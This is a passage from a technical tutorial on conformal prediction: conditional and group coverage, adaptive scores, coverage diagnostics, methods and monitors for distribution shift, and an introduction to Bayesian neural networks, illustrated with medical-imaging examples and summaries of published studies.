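The argument also applies to a fixed list of labels, even though no set can then be infinite. The pocket might consist entirely of cancers, or entirely of normal tissue, so the set must include each label with a probability of about 0.9 whatever the image shows. The average set then contains at least about 2.7 of the three labels. The random scores described earlier produce such sets, which have 90% coverage at every input. Fully conditional coverage is therefore possible, but only with sets about as uninformative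 as random ones.

Digital images are not strictly continuous, since each pixel has finitely many values, but the argument requires only that the labelled data almost certainly do not contain the new image. Premise 2 is easier to dispute, because tumours have a maximum size and similar images usually have similar diagnoses. But a guarantee that uses these facts depends on assumptions about the data.

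### Asking for less

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker goal, coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Suppose the hospital wants 90% coverage in every subgroup of at least 5% of patients. It can get this by asking for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one subgroup of 5%, that subgroup's miss rate would be 0.005/0.05 = 10%.

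If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, this widens the interval from ±3.3 mm to ±5.6 mm. It also raises the minimum number of calibration examples needed for a finite threshold from 9 to 199.

Barber and colleagues proved that no method does much better. Let $L_P(c)$ be the shortest average interval length that gives overall coverage c, for someone who knows the true distribution P. If the inputs are continuous, any method with the subgroup guarantee has an expected length of at least

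$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1-c\alpha\delta)$$

At c = 1, this is the length of the best 99.5% intervals. With smaller values of c, the method uses even wider intervals but returns an empty set for some patients at random. Because c is never below 0.9, this can reduce the length by at most 10%.

The goal is demanding because it applies to every subgroup, including ones nobody would think of. A finite sample cannot show whether tiny details of the image determine the diagnosis. If they do, the patients whose prediction sets miss the diagnosis form a subgroup that could be defined from their images, and coverage in that subgroup is zero. The only ways to prevent this are to make misses very rare or to make them random.

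A patient probably cares much more about coverage among similar patients than among arbitrary collections of dissimilar ones. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to a chosen family of subgroups. Their method computes a threshold for each subgroup and uses the largest one that applies to each patient. A woman over 70 with inflamed tissue would get the largest of the thresholds for women, people over 70, patients with inflamed tissue, and everyone.

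Whether the resulting intervals are useful depends on how rich the family is. Barber and colleagues measure this by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input features. When the dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled examples, the lower bound above applies again, this time for a slightly stronger guarantee that covers all exchangeable data. For example, with 400 labelled images and 1,000 features per image, the dimension is 1,001, which exceeds the threshold of 802.

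The intervals are close to the best of their kind if the dimension is well below δn/log²n, up to a constant. For 10,000 images and subgroups of 5%, that expression is only about 6. So the hospital can protect a short list of groups, but it has far too little data to protect every neighbourhood in the space of images.

### Scores that adapt to the input

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes methods that aim for conditional coverage as approximations to one quantity, the threshold that the true answer's score would stay below with probability 1 − α at the given input. One way is to design the score so that this threshold is roughly the same for all inputs.

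Adaptive prediction sets do this for classifiers. Let π₁(x), π₂(x) and so on be the labels in order from most to least probable. The score of the k-th label is the total probability of all labels up to and including it:

$$s(x, \pi_k(x)) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{\pi_j(x)}(x)$$

Calibration gives a threshold in the usual way. For a new image, the method adds labels in order until their total probability reaches the threshold.

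Suppose the threshold is 0.92, and a new image has probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.20 for benign and 0.10 for cancer. The running totals are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00, so the total reaches 0.92 only with the third label, and the set is {normal, benign, cancer}. The plain score, one minus the label's probability, led to a probability cut-off of 0.28 in the earlier example. Only normal is above that cut-off here, so the plain score would return {normal}. Both methods return {normal} for an image with a probability of 0.93 for normal.

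If the probabilities were correct, each adaptive set would have at least a 92% chance of containing the true label, for easy and hard images alike. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the plain score gives the smallest sets on average, but these sets tend to contain the true label too rarely for hard subgroups and too often for easy ones.

Conformalized quantile regression, which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, is a similar idea for numerical outputs. The model predicts two quantiles for each input, such as the diameters that 5% and 95% of similar tumours stay below. To learn the 95% quantile, training penalises each millimetre of underestimation 19 times as heavily as a millimetre of overestimation. Let $l(x)$ be the lower quantile and $u(x)$ the upper one. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the two, and it is negative if the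 value falls between them:

$$s(x,y) = \max\{l(x) - y,\; y - u(x)\}$$

With a calibrated threshold $q$, the prediction interval is

$$C(x) = [\,l(x) - q,\; u(x) + q\,]$$

If the quantiles are 10 and 13 mm for a sharp image and 6 and 20 mm for a blurred one, a threshold of 0.5 mm gives intervals of 9.5 to 13.5 mm and 5.5 to 20.5 mm. The plain residual score would make both intervals equally wide. A third option, the standardised residual, divides the prediction error by the model's estimate of the typical error size at that input.

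These scores change how coverage is distributed over the inputs, but the guarantee is still marginal. They also depend on the model being less confident on hard inputs. If the classifier assigns inflamed cancers a 0.97 probability of being "normal", adaptive prediction sets will also return {normal} for them.

### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

If the hospital records which patients have inflamed tissue, it can calibrate each group separately. The proof for split conformal prediction then applies within each group, so both get at least 90% coverage. Coverage for the larger group falls from 95% to about 90%, and its expected misses rise from 45 to 90 per 1,000 patients. A hospital that does not want this can keep the old threshold for the larger group, but that group's prediction sets will then be larger than the target requires. Equal coverage does not ensure that pathologists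 make equally good decisions in both groups.

Using a separate threshold for each group leaves less calibration data for each threshold. With 1,000 calibration images, 100 of them inflamed, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for the larger group and 3 for the smaller. If the hospital divides patients by two sexes, five age bands, four scanners and three biopsy sites, it has 120 groups with about 8 images each. A 90% threshold requires at least 9 images, so in a typical group every prediction set would contain all three labels.

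The hospital does not know the true label of a new image, so with thresholds by class it tests each candidate label against the threshold for that label. Suppose the thresholds for the plain score are 0.45 for normal, 0.70 for benign and 0.88 for cancer. An image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13, in that order, has scores of 0.30, 0.83 and 0.87, so its set is {normal, cancer}. The set leaves out benign, although benign is more probable than cancer, because the threshold for cancer is higher. Equal coverage by class requires that higher threshold when the classifier often gives true cancers a low probability.

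### Reweighted and local guarantees

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a guarantee that includes groups as a special case. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, restate it in terms of weights. The user chooses a family of functions f that assign weights to patients. For every non-negative f in the family, coverage in the reweighted population must be at least 1 − α:

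$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}]}{\mathbb{E}[f(X)]} \ge 1-\alpha$$

For example, weights of 9 for inflamed tissue and 1 for other tissue describe a population in which half the patients have inflamed tissue. The hospital's original sets would have only (0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 70% coverage in that population. Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it give group-conditional coverage, and the groups may overlap. Weights can also vary gradually, such as with age.

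To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, fitted to the calibration scores by quantile regression. The guarantee is exact if the family consists of weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès give only approximate guarantees for richer families. If the family contained every possible weighting, the guarantee would amount to fully conditional coverage, and the impossibility theorem would apply.

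Lee and Ren instead limit the overall size of the miss rates across the whole family, usually measured by their root mean square. In the hospital, the average miss rate is 0.10, but the root mean square over patients is √(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²) ≈ 0.18, because it gives extra weight to concentrated misses. If the family separates the affected patients from the rest, a limit of 0.10 on the root mean square allows a complete loss of coverage for at most 1% of patients, compared with 10% under the ordinary guarantee. Lee and Ren's guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution, but it does not identify which patients are in the 1%.

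Localised methods calibrate mainly on examples close to the new input. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) proved finite-sample bounds on the conditional coverage error of one such method, assuming that the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the input. One part of the error grows with the width of the neighbourhood, because distant examples resemble the new case less, and the other shrinks as the calibration set grows. A narrow neighbourhood therefore gives little bias but needs a lot of calibration data.

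### Testing whether misses are predictable

A hospital can check coverage by group on labelled test data, but only for groups it has thought of. If it does not record inflammation, it will see 90% coverage and no sign of a problem. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the search for overlooked groups into a classification problem. They mark each test example as covered or missed and train a second model to predict this from the input. If coverage is 90% at every input, no model can do better than always predicting 0.90. If the second model does better than that on held-out examples, coverage differs from 90% for some inputs.

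Their recommended measure estimates the average absolute difference between coverage at an input and the target. The second model only has to predict whether coverage is above or below 90%. In the hospital example, a model that recognises inflamed tissue would give 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points, half from overcoverage and half from undercoverage. A weaker model would give a smaller number, so apart from sampling error, the measure is a lower bound on the true difference. A value near zero may mean that coverage is even or that the second model was too weak to find the pattern.

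Braun and colleagues tested this on simulated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the noise. With 1,500 test examples, their measure gave 9.1 points for ordinary conformal intervals, where the true value was 9.8, and about zero for ideal intervals. The common practice of grouping inputs into clusters barely distinguished them, giving 1.6 points for the ordinary intervals and 1.4 for the ideal ones. Another common measure, worst-slab coverage, is the lowest coverage found in any slice of the input space. It was 79% for the ideal intervals, even though their true coverage was 90% everywhere, because a search over many slices finds some with low coverage by chance.

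They then compared conformal methods on 12 regression data sets, six of which had a single numerical output. The table gives the estimated average deviation from 90% coverage on those six, in percentage points.

| Data set | Plain residual | Conformalized quantile regression | Standardised residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ailerons | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| bank8FM | 9.8 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| cpu_act | 9.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
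| house_8L | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| miami | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| sulfur | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Adapting to the input usually helped. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend quantile regression over standardised residuals, but here the standardised residual did as well or better on all six data sets. It gave narrower intervals than the plain residual on five of them. This does not settle which score is better in general, because some of the team had worked on a version of the standardised residual and the results depend on how well each underlying model was fitted. Across all the methods, better conditional coverage often came with larger sets.

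The results for image classifiers are less encouraging. On four standard image collections, adaptive prediction sets had a larger average deviation than the plain score. The deviations were 7.2 and 1.6 points respectively on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 15.0 and 14.5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ranking reversed under a measure that penalises extreme failures more heavily. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the plain score's empty sets, which have no coverage. They suspect that better calibrated classifiers would improve both methods. Users therefore cannot assume that an adaptive score improves conditional coverage without measuring it on their own classifier.

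Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, use a similar second model to find where coverage fails. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, plain residual intervals had close to 90% coverage overall but too little during commuting hours, when demand varies most. Standardised residuals and conformalized quantile regression both reduced the problem, and quantile regression gave the most even coverage over the day. The second model can also estimate coverage for each new input, which would let a hospital flag images whose sets are probably unreliable. In simulations, the second model needed about 800 examples, and a simple linear version could miss nonlinear patterns.

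Small samples can also make coverage look uneven when it is not. Colombo measures unevenness by the variance of coverage across inputs, estimating coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with a 95% target, four conformal methods had estimated variances of 0.007 to 0.008. If the study used all 60,000 images, its formula gives 8 neighbours per estimate. Chance alone would then produce a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/8 ≈ 0.006, even with 95% coverage everywhere, so these figures are weak evidence of which method has the most even coverage.

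No test can detect a failure in cases that its data do not contain. Among 800 test patients, about 80 would have inflamed tissue, enough for a good classifier to detect that their prediction sets usually omit the true label. If the failures instead involved a condition that affects one patient in 10,000, the test data would probably contain no such patient.

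## When deployment data differ from calibration data

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from laboratory results and medical history. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibrating prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, and 61 for testing, then applied the same models and thresholds to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

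| Model | Coverage in Vellore | Coverage in Boston | Empty sets in Boston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 0% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 20% |
| Gradient boosting | 97% | 23% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 1% |

Logistic regression returned a single-label prediction set for each of the 97 Boston patients, and 23 of those labels were correct. Exactly 23 patients had the disease, so the model may have labelled everyone ill. Gradient boosting returned an empty set for more than half of the patients, a warning sign that a user could have noticed without knowing any diagnoses. Logistic regression and naive Bayes returned almost no empty sets.

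The coverage proof does not assume that a model's probabilities are calibrated, although Eniolade attributes logistic regression's 80% coverage in Vellore to poor calibration. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, chance alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so 80% is low but not extraordinary.

Chance cannot explain the Boston results. The coverage proof requires a fixed score and exchangeable data. The score was fixed because Eniolade trained the models on other patients, but the data were not exchangeable because the Boston patients differed systematically from the 60 calibration patients. In Vellore, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, including appetite and urine sugar, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Vellore values. The Vellore data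 set included diagnoses, but for Boston Eniolade defined the disease by a cut-off on estimated kidney function.

The difference in disease rates explains little of the lost coverage. The random forest's prediction sets left out the correct label for only 2 of the 61 Vellore test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy ones, coverage at Boston's disease rate would still be about 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 91% = 93%. The models' failure to separate ill patients from healthy ones in Boston mattered more. They had ranked every ill patient above every healthy one in Vellore, but in Boston they ranked a random ill patient above a random healthy one only 48% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

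The Boston data are a small demonstration sample meant for developing software. Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test, and the results are not an estimate of how the models would perform at a hospital that records all 24 inputs.

### Four kinds of shift

The Boston patients differed in several ways at once. It helps to separate the possible changes, because each needs a different remedy:

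- Input shift, or covariate shift, changes how common different inputs are. For example, a laboratory starts scanning most of its slides at night, when the images are blurrier. An image with a given appearance is still as likely to show cancer as before.
- Label shift changes the proportions of the classes. A hospital becomes a referral centre and sees more cancer, but the cancers look the same as before.
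- Concept shift changes the relation between input and answer. A new guideline reclassifies a growth pattern from benign to cancer, so the same image now has a different correct label.
- Drift is a change that builds up over time. A stain fades over several months, for example, and each week's images look slightly paler than the last.

Label shift is easy to overlook because each image looks familiar. In the earlier hospital example, the sets covered 96% of normal tissue but only 55% of cancers. If the share of cancers rises from 10% to 30% and the share of normal tissue falls from 60% to 40%, overall coverage drops from 90% to about 82%. Separate thresholds for each class prevent this drop, because if every class has 90% coverage and the kinds of images within each class stay the same, overall coverage is 90% for any mix of classes. A hospital that knows the new proportions can instead weight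 its calibration images to match them, a method that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, observed both problems in real tissue images. They trained tumour classifiers on images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on new images from the same clinics but not on images from two other clinics. It also missed the target when they resampled the original clinics' images to change the class proportions.

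Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two other clinics restored coverage. This is the simplest remedy, and it works for any kind of shift as long as the data do not shift again. However, every site needs its own labelled images, and recalibration does not improve the model. In Boston, a model that ranks patients no better than chance would have to return both labels for more than half of them to reach 90% coverage.

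### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the inputs have shifted, a laboratory can correct for it without labelling any new images. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration score by how much more common its input is in deployment than in calibration:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

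Suppose a laboratory calibrates on 500 day images and 500 night images, but 90% of the images in deployment are night images. Each day image in the calibration set then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each night image gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. These weights assume that, within both the day and night groups, images have the same distribution in calibration and deployment.

The threshold is the smallest score such that calibration scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new image's weight. The method treats that image's score as infinite because the true score is unknown. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

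For a new night image, the total weight is 500 × 0.2 + 500 × 1.8 + 1.8 = 1,001.8. At most a tenth of that, about 100.2, may lie above the threshold. The new image's weight of 1.8 counts toward this limit, which leaves 98.4 for the calibration images. The table shows how the threshold might change if night images are harder to classify.

| | Day scores above the threshold | Night scores above the threshold | Their total weight | Coverage in use |
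| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary threshold | 10 of 500 | 89 of 500 | 162.2 | 84% |
| Weighted threshold | 2 of 500 | 54 of 500 | 97.6 | 90% |

The proof changes only one step of the original argument. Imagine that someone shuffles the 1,000 calibration images together with the new one and asks which is the new one. If the data are exchangeable, each image has a 1 in 1,001 chance. Here a night image is nine times as likely as a day image to be the new one. In general, the probability that image i is the new one is

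$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)}$$

The new score's rank is therefore no longer uniform, but its distribution is known, and a weighted threshold gives at least 90% coverage.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative because the day images contribute little. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 1,000²/1,640 ≈ 610, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 610 unweighted images.

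In practice, the laboratory must estimate the weights, which it can do by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration images from deployment images. If that classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and an artificial shift. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the outcomes, intervals with the true weights covered 90.8%, and intervals with estimated weights covered 91.0%. Estimating weights is much harder for images with thousands of pixels.

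If the laboratory wrongly estimates that 70% of images are night images, the weights are 0.6 for day and 1.4 for night. About 6 day scores and 67 night scores then lie above the threshold, and coverage in use is 88%. An error in the other direction makes the sets larger than they need to be. Even correct weights do not help against concept shift, such as a new definition of cancer, because they depend only on the inputs.

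The method cannot handle an input type that is missing from the calibration data. If the laboratory calibrated only on day images, the weight of a night image would be 0.9/0, a case the theorem excludes. A good second classifier would recognise night images as new and give them enormous weights. Once the new image alone holds more than 10% of the total weight, no finite threshold is high enough, so the prediction set contains every label. This amounts to abstaining, which is the safe outcome. A second classifier that failed to distinguish day from night would instead lead to ordinary-looking sets with no coverage guarantee.

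In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets with a target coverage of 95%. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every data set. The hard shifts included concrete older than any tested specimen and an engine fault absent from the training data. Under these shifts, the 11 methods that always return an interval, including Bayesian ones, had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

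Weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in close to 95% of the rest. The abstentions came from having too few relevant calibration examples, and knowing the exact weights did not reduce them. On the concrete data, the method answered few cases and its intervals contained the true value in only 67% of those, so a finite interval did not prove that the method was reliable.

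### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Weighted conformal prediction requires the laboratory to know what has changed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, only checks whether recent sets contained the true answer. After each image, it updates the miscoverage level used for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

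Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which makes the next prediction set larger. A hit raises the level by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

If the level starts at 0.1 and a new stain causes three misses in a row, the level falls to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. While the level is negative, each set contains every label, so the next seven sets cannot miss. The level then returns to zero, and the method starts producing smaller sets again.

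The long-run guarantee follows from the fact that the level cannot run away:

1. If the level is below 0, the set contains every label, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. A miss can only happen at a level of 0 or more, and it lowers the level by less than γ. The level therefore never falls below −γ.
2. If the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. By the same reasoning, it never exceeds 1 + γ.
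3. Adding up the updates over T images gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t)$.
4. Rearranging this and using the limits on the level gives

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.95/(0.05T) = 19/T. After 1,000 images, the miss rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%. This holds for any model and any sequence of images. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments to keep the set sizes steadier. The bound is then 181/T, so the same guarantee takes almost ten times as many images.

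The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the whole sequence. Suppose each day brings 90 easy images followed by 10 hard ones at night, and the level is 0.1 in the morning. If the sets for all 90 easy images are correct, the level rises to 0.55, so the method starts the night with its smallest sets. If it then misses all 10 night images, the level returns to 0.1 and the cycle repeats. Coverage is exactly 90% every day, but no patient imaged at night gets a correct set. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one.

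Gibbs and Candès proved a result about coverage at individual moments, but it assumes a model of how the environment changes. If the changes are small, coverage is close to the target at most moments. Larger steps give a better bound when the data shift faster.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method by predicting the volatility of 12 stocks and the vote totals of about 3,000 counties in the 2020 American presidential election. Its coverage stayed close to 90% throughout, whereas coverage with a fixed level fell during the 2008 financial crisis and whenever the vote count moved to a new time zone.

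Stock prices and vote counts arrive soon after the prediction, but a biopsy result may take days. During that time, the method keeps using an outdated level. If pathologists check only the cases that look suspicious, the misses it records also come from an unrepresentative sample. Gibbs and Candès left delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem.

### How much coverage a gradual change can cost

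A laboratory that keeps a fixed procedure may still want to know how much coverage it can lose. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) gave a general bound in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The user assigns each calibration example a fixed weight between 0 and 1, such as a lower weight for older images, and computes a weighted threshold. Coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}\big(S(Z), S(Z^i)\big), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j} w_j}$$

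Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new example, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. S(Z) is the list of scores for the examples in Z. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the distances between S(Z) and $S(Z^i)$ are zero and the full guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

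Suppose a fading stain changes the distribution by at most 0.0001 per image. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration images, the bound guarantees that coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points, to 80%. If each image instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 2 points. This weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 200, which makes coverage more variable.

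A sudden change is harder to handle. With the same weights, the possible loss of coverage is 0.99 to the power of the number of images since the change. There is therefore no guarantee immediately after the change, but the possible loss falls to about 37 percentage points after 100 images and 5 after 300.

The distances are also unknown in practice, so a laboratory cannot calculate its own guarantee from this formula. The bound is most useful for choosing weights and for explaining why small violations of exchangeability usually have little effect on coverage. It depends on the scores, not the raw images, so a change in a part of the image that the model does not use does not increase the bound.

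Barber and colleagues tested the approach on two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes. Giving recent data more weight raised coverage to 89.0%. Fitting the model mainly to recent data as well raised it to 89.3%, with narrower intervals than the ordinary method produced. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which confirms that the order of the data caused the shortfall.

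### Alarms for a failure of exchangeability

Conformal scores can also show that the data have changed. For each new image with a known label, the laboratory computes a p-value, which is the fraction of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the images become harder for the model, small p-values become more common.

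A conformal test martingale tests exchangeability by betting against it. The capital starts at 1 and is multiplied after each image by, for example, 1.5 − p, where p is the image's conformal p-value. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1, so the capital is not expected to grow. If a new scanner produces p-values around 0.1, the factor is about 1.4, and the capital passes 100 after about 14 images. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1% if the data are exchangeable. The laboratory can therefore check the capital after every image and raise an alarm when it reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

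Vovk, Petej and colleagues tested such alarms on models that predict wine quality in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). They trained the models on white wines and then switched to red. With a random forest and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error. The absolute error, the usual score for prediction intervals, may therefore be a poor choice for monitoring. The delay was 29 wines with a score that measured only the distance to the nearest training input, which requires no quality ratings.

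An alarm based only on inputs also goes off for harmless changes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *WATCH* by running two monitors side by side. The first uses only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the system starts reweighting the calibration data. The second tests whether the reweighted p-values are still uniform.

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Likely cause |
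| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | Quiet | No detected change |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild input shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input shift too severe for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In data from a medical spending survey, Prinster and colleagues introduced an input shift that did not reduce coverage. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted martingale did not, and the intervals became narrower. After a concept shift, the weighted martingale took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 for a similar test that tracked the miss rate directly.

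The table can suggest the cause but can't prove it. Label shift usually changes both the mix of inputs and the probability of cancer for a given image, so it could set off both alarms and be mistaken for a severe input shift. The weighted monitor also needs true labels, and during a delay of 116 cases, 116 patients receive unreliable prediction sets.

Conformal alarms cannot detect some changes in the data. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated an input and an outcome with a correlation of 0.5, both with a mean of 0. Moving both means to 2 raised the betting capital above 10²⁵⁵. Moving the input's mean to 20 and the outcome's to 10 had no effect, because the outcome still depended on the input in the same way and the scores kept the same distribution. The prediction intervals also kept their coverage and width.

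That reassurance applies only to average coverage. If a new scanner makes images of young patients easier for the model and those of old patients harder, the two effects can cancel out in the p-values. Only a separate monitor for each group would reveal this.

When coverage collapses, the scores usually change a lot. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, the scores rose sharply in the prediction tasks where coverage failed worst. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores was between 0.68 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage lost at a fixed threshold cannot exceed this gap, so a hospital with a small labelled sample from a new site could use the gap as a rough check.

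*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) combines monitoring with adaptation by building a drift detector into the method, since prediction sets can often miss the true value if the threshold was set before a change. The detector compares coverage errors from many starting points, because errors from an oscillating drift can cancel out when measured from only one.

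However, *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a monitor's scores may stop being exchangeable if the model keeps updating itself on the data it receives. Each prediction error then influences later ones, and the 1% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

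## Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many settings of its weights, so its predictions are less confident where settings that fit the training data equally well disagree. Conformal prediction instead leaves a trained network unchanged and calibrates a threshold on its outputs.

### The posterior over weights

Let w stand for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. (These weights are the network's parameters, unrelated to the weights on calibration examples in the previous section.) The user chooses a prior p(w), usually an independent normal distribution with mean 0 for each weight. For a classifier, the likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the softmax probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

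$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The prediction for a new input x averages over this posterior. In practice, one averages over K settings drawn from it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, w_k)$$

Suppose three settings of a network's weights give a piece of bladder tissue cancer probabilities of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.35. The user sees the average, 0.47, instead of the 0.97 that the first setting alone would have given. If all three settings had given 0.97, the average would also have been 0.97. Averaging therefore helps with unfamiliar tissue only if the settings give different probabilities for it.

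Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, looks for the single most probable w given the data and a normal prior. This w is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

### A model with one weight

For the model y = wx + noise, one can calculate the posterior exactly. Suppose the prior for w has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the data are four observations at x = 1, each with y = 1. With normal distributions, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up. The prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes x² = 1, so

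$$\text{Var}(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2, \qquad \text{E}(w \mid D) = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The prediction wx has variance 0.2x², which is 0 at x = 0, 0.2 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10. For a new observation, the noise adds 1 to this variance.

Missing data alone does not explain the large variance at x = 10, because there are no data at x = 0 either and the variance there is zero. Every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0, whatever the value of w. Even a thousand observations of y = 3 at x = 0 would therefore leave the posterior unchanged, and the model would still predict an average outcome of 0 there with zero variance.

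Adding an intercept with its own prior variance of 1 changes the variance of the prediction to (5x² − 8x + 5)/9, which is 0.56 at x = 0, 0.22 at x = 1 and 47 at x = 10. The data are the same, so where the predictions are uncertain depends on the assumed form of the model.

The observed outcomes do not affect these variances. Outcomes of 5, −3, 4 and −2 also add to 4, so they give the same posterior for w, although they are far too scattered for a noise variance of 1.

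In a neural network, the final layer applies weights like these to features that the earlier layers have computed. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules and are Bayesian only in this layer. If the weights are independent, the variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where $z_i$ is a feature and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its weight. When the training data grew from 1% to 20% of the available set, the average $\sigma_i$ rose from 0.05 to 0.11, yet the predictions became more certain. The earlier layers had learned to put large feature values where the weights were well determined. A wide posterior over weights therefore need not mean uncertain predictions. By the same formula, an unfamiliar input whose features happen to be near zero would get a confident prediction.

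### Why large networks need approximations

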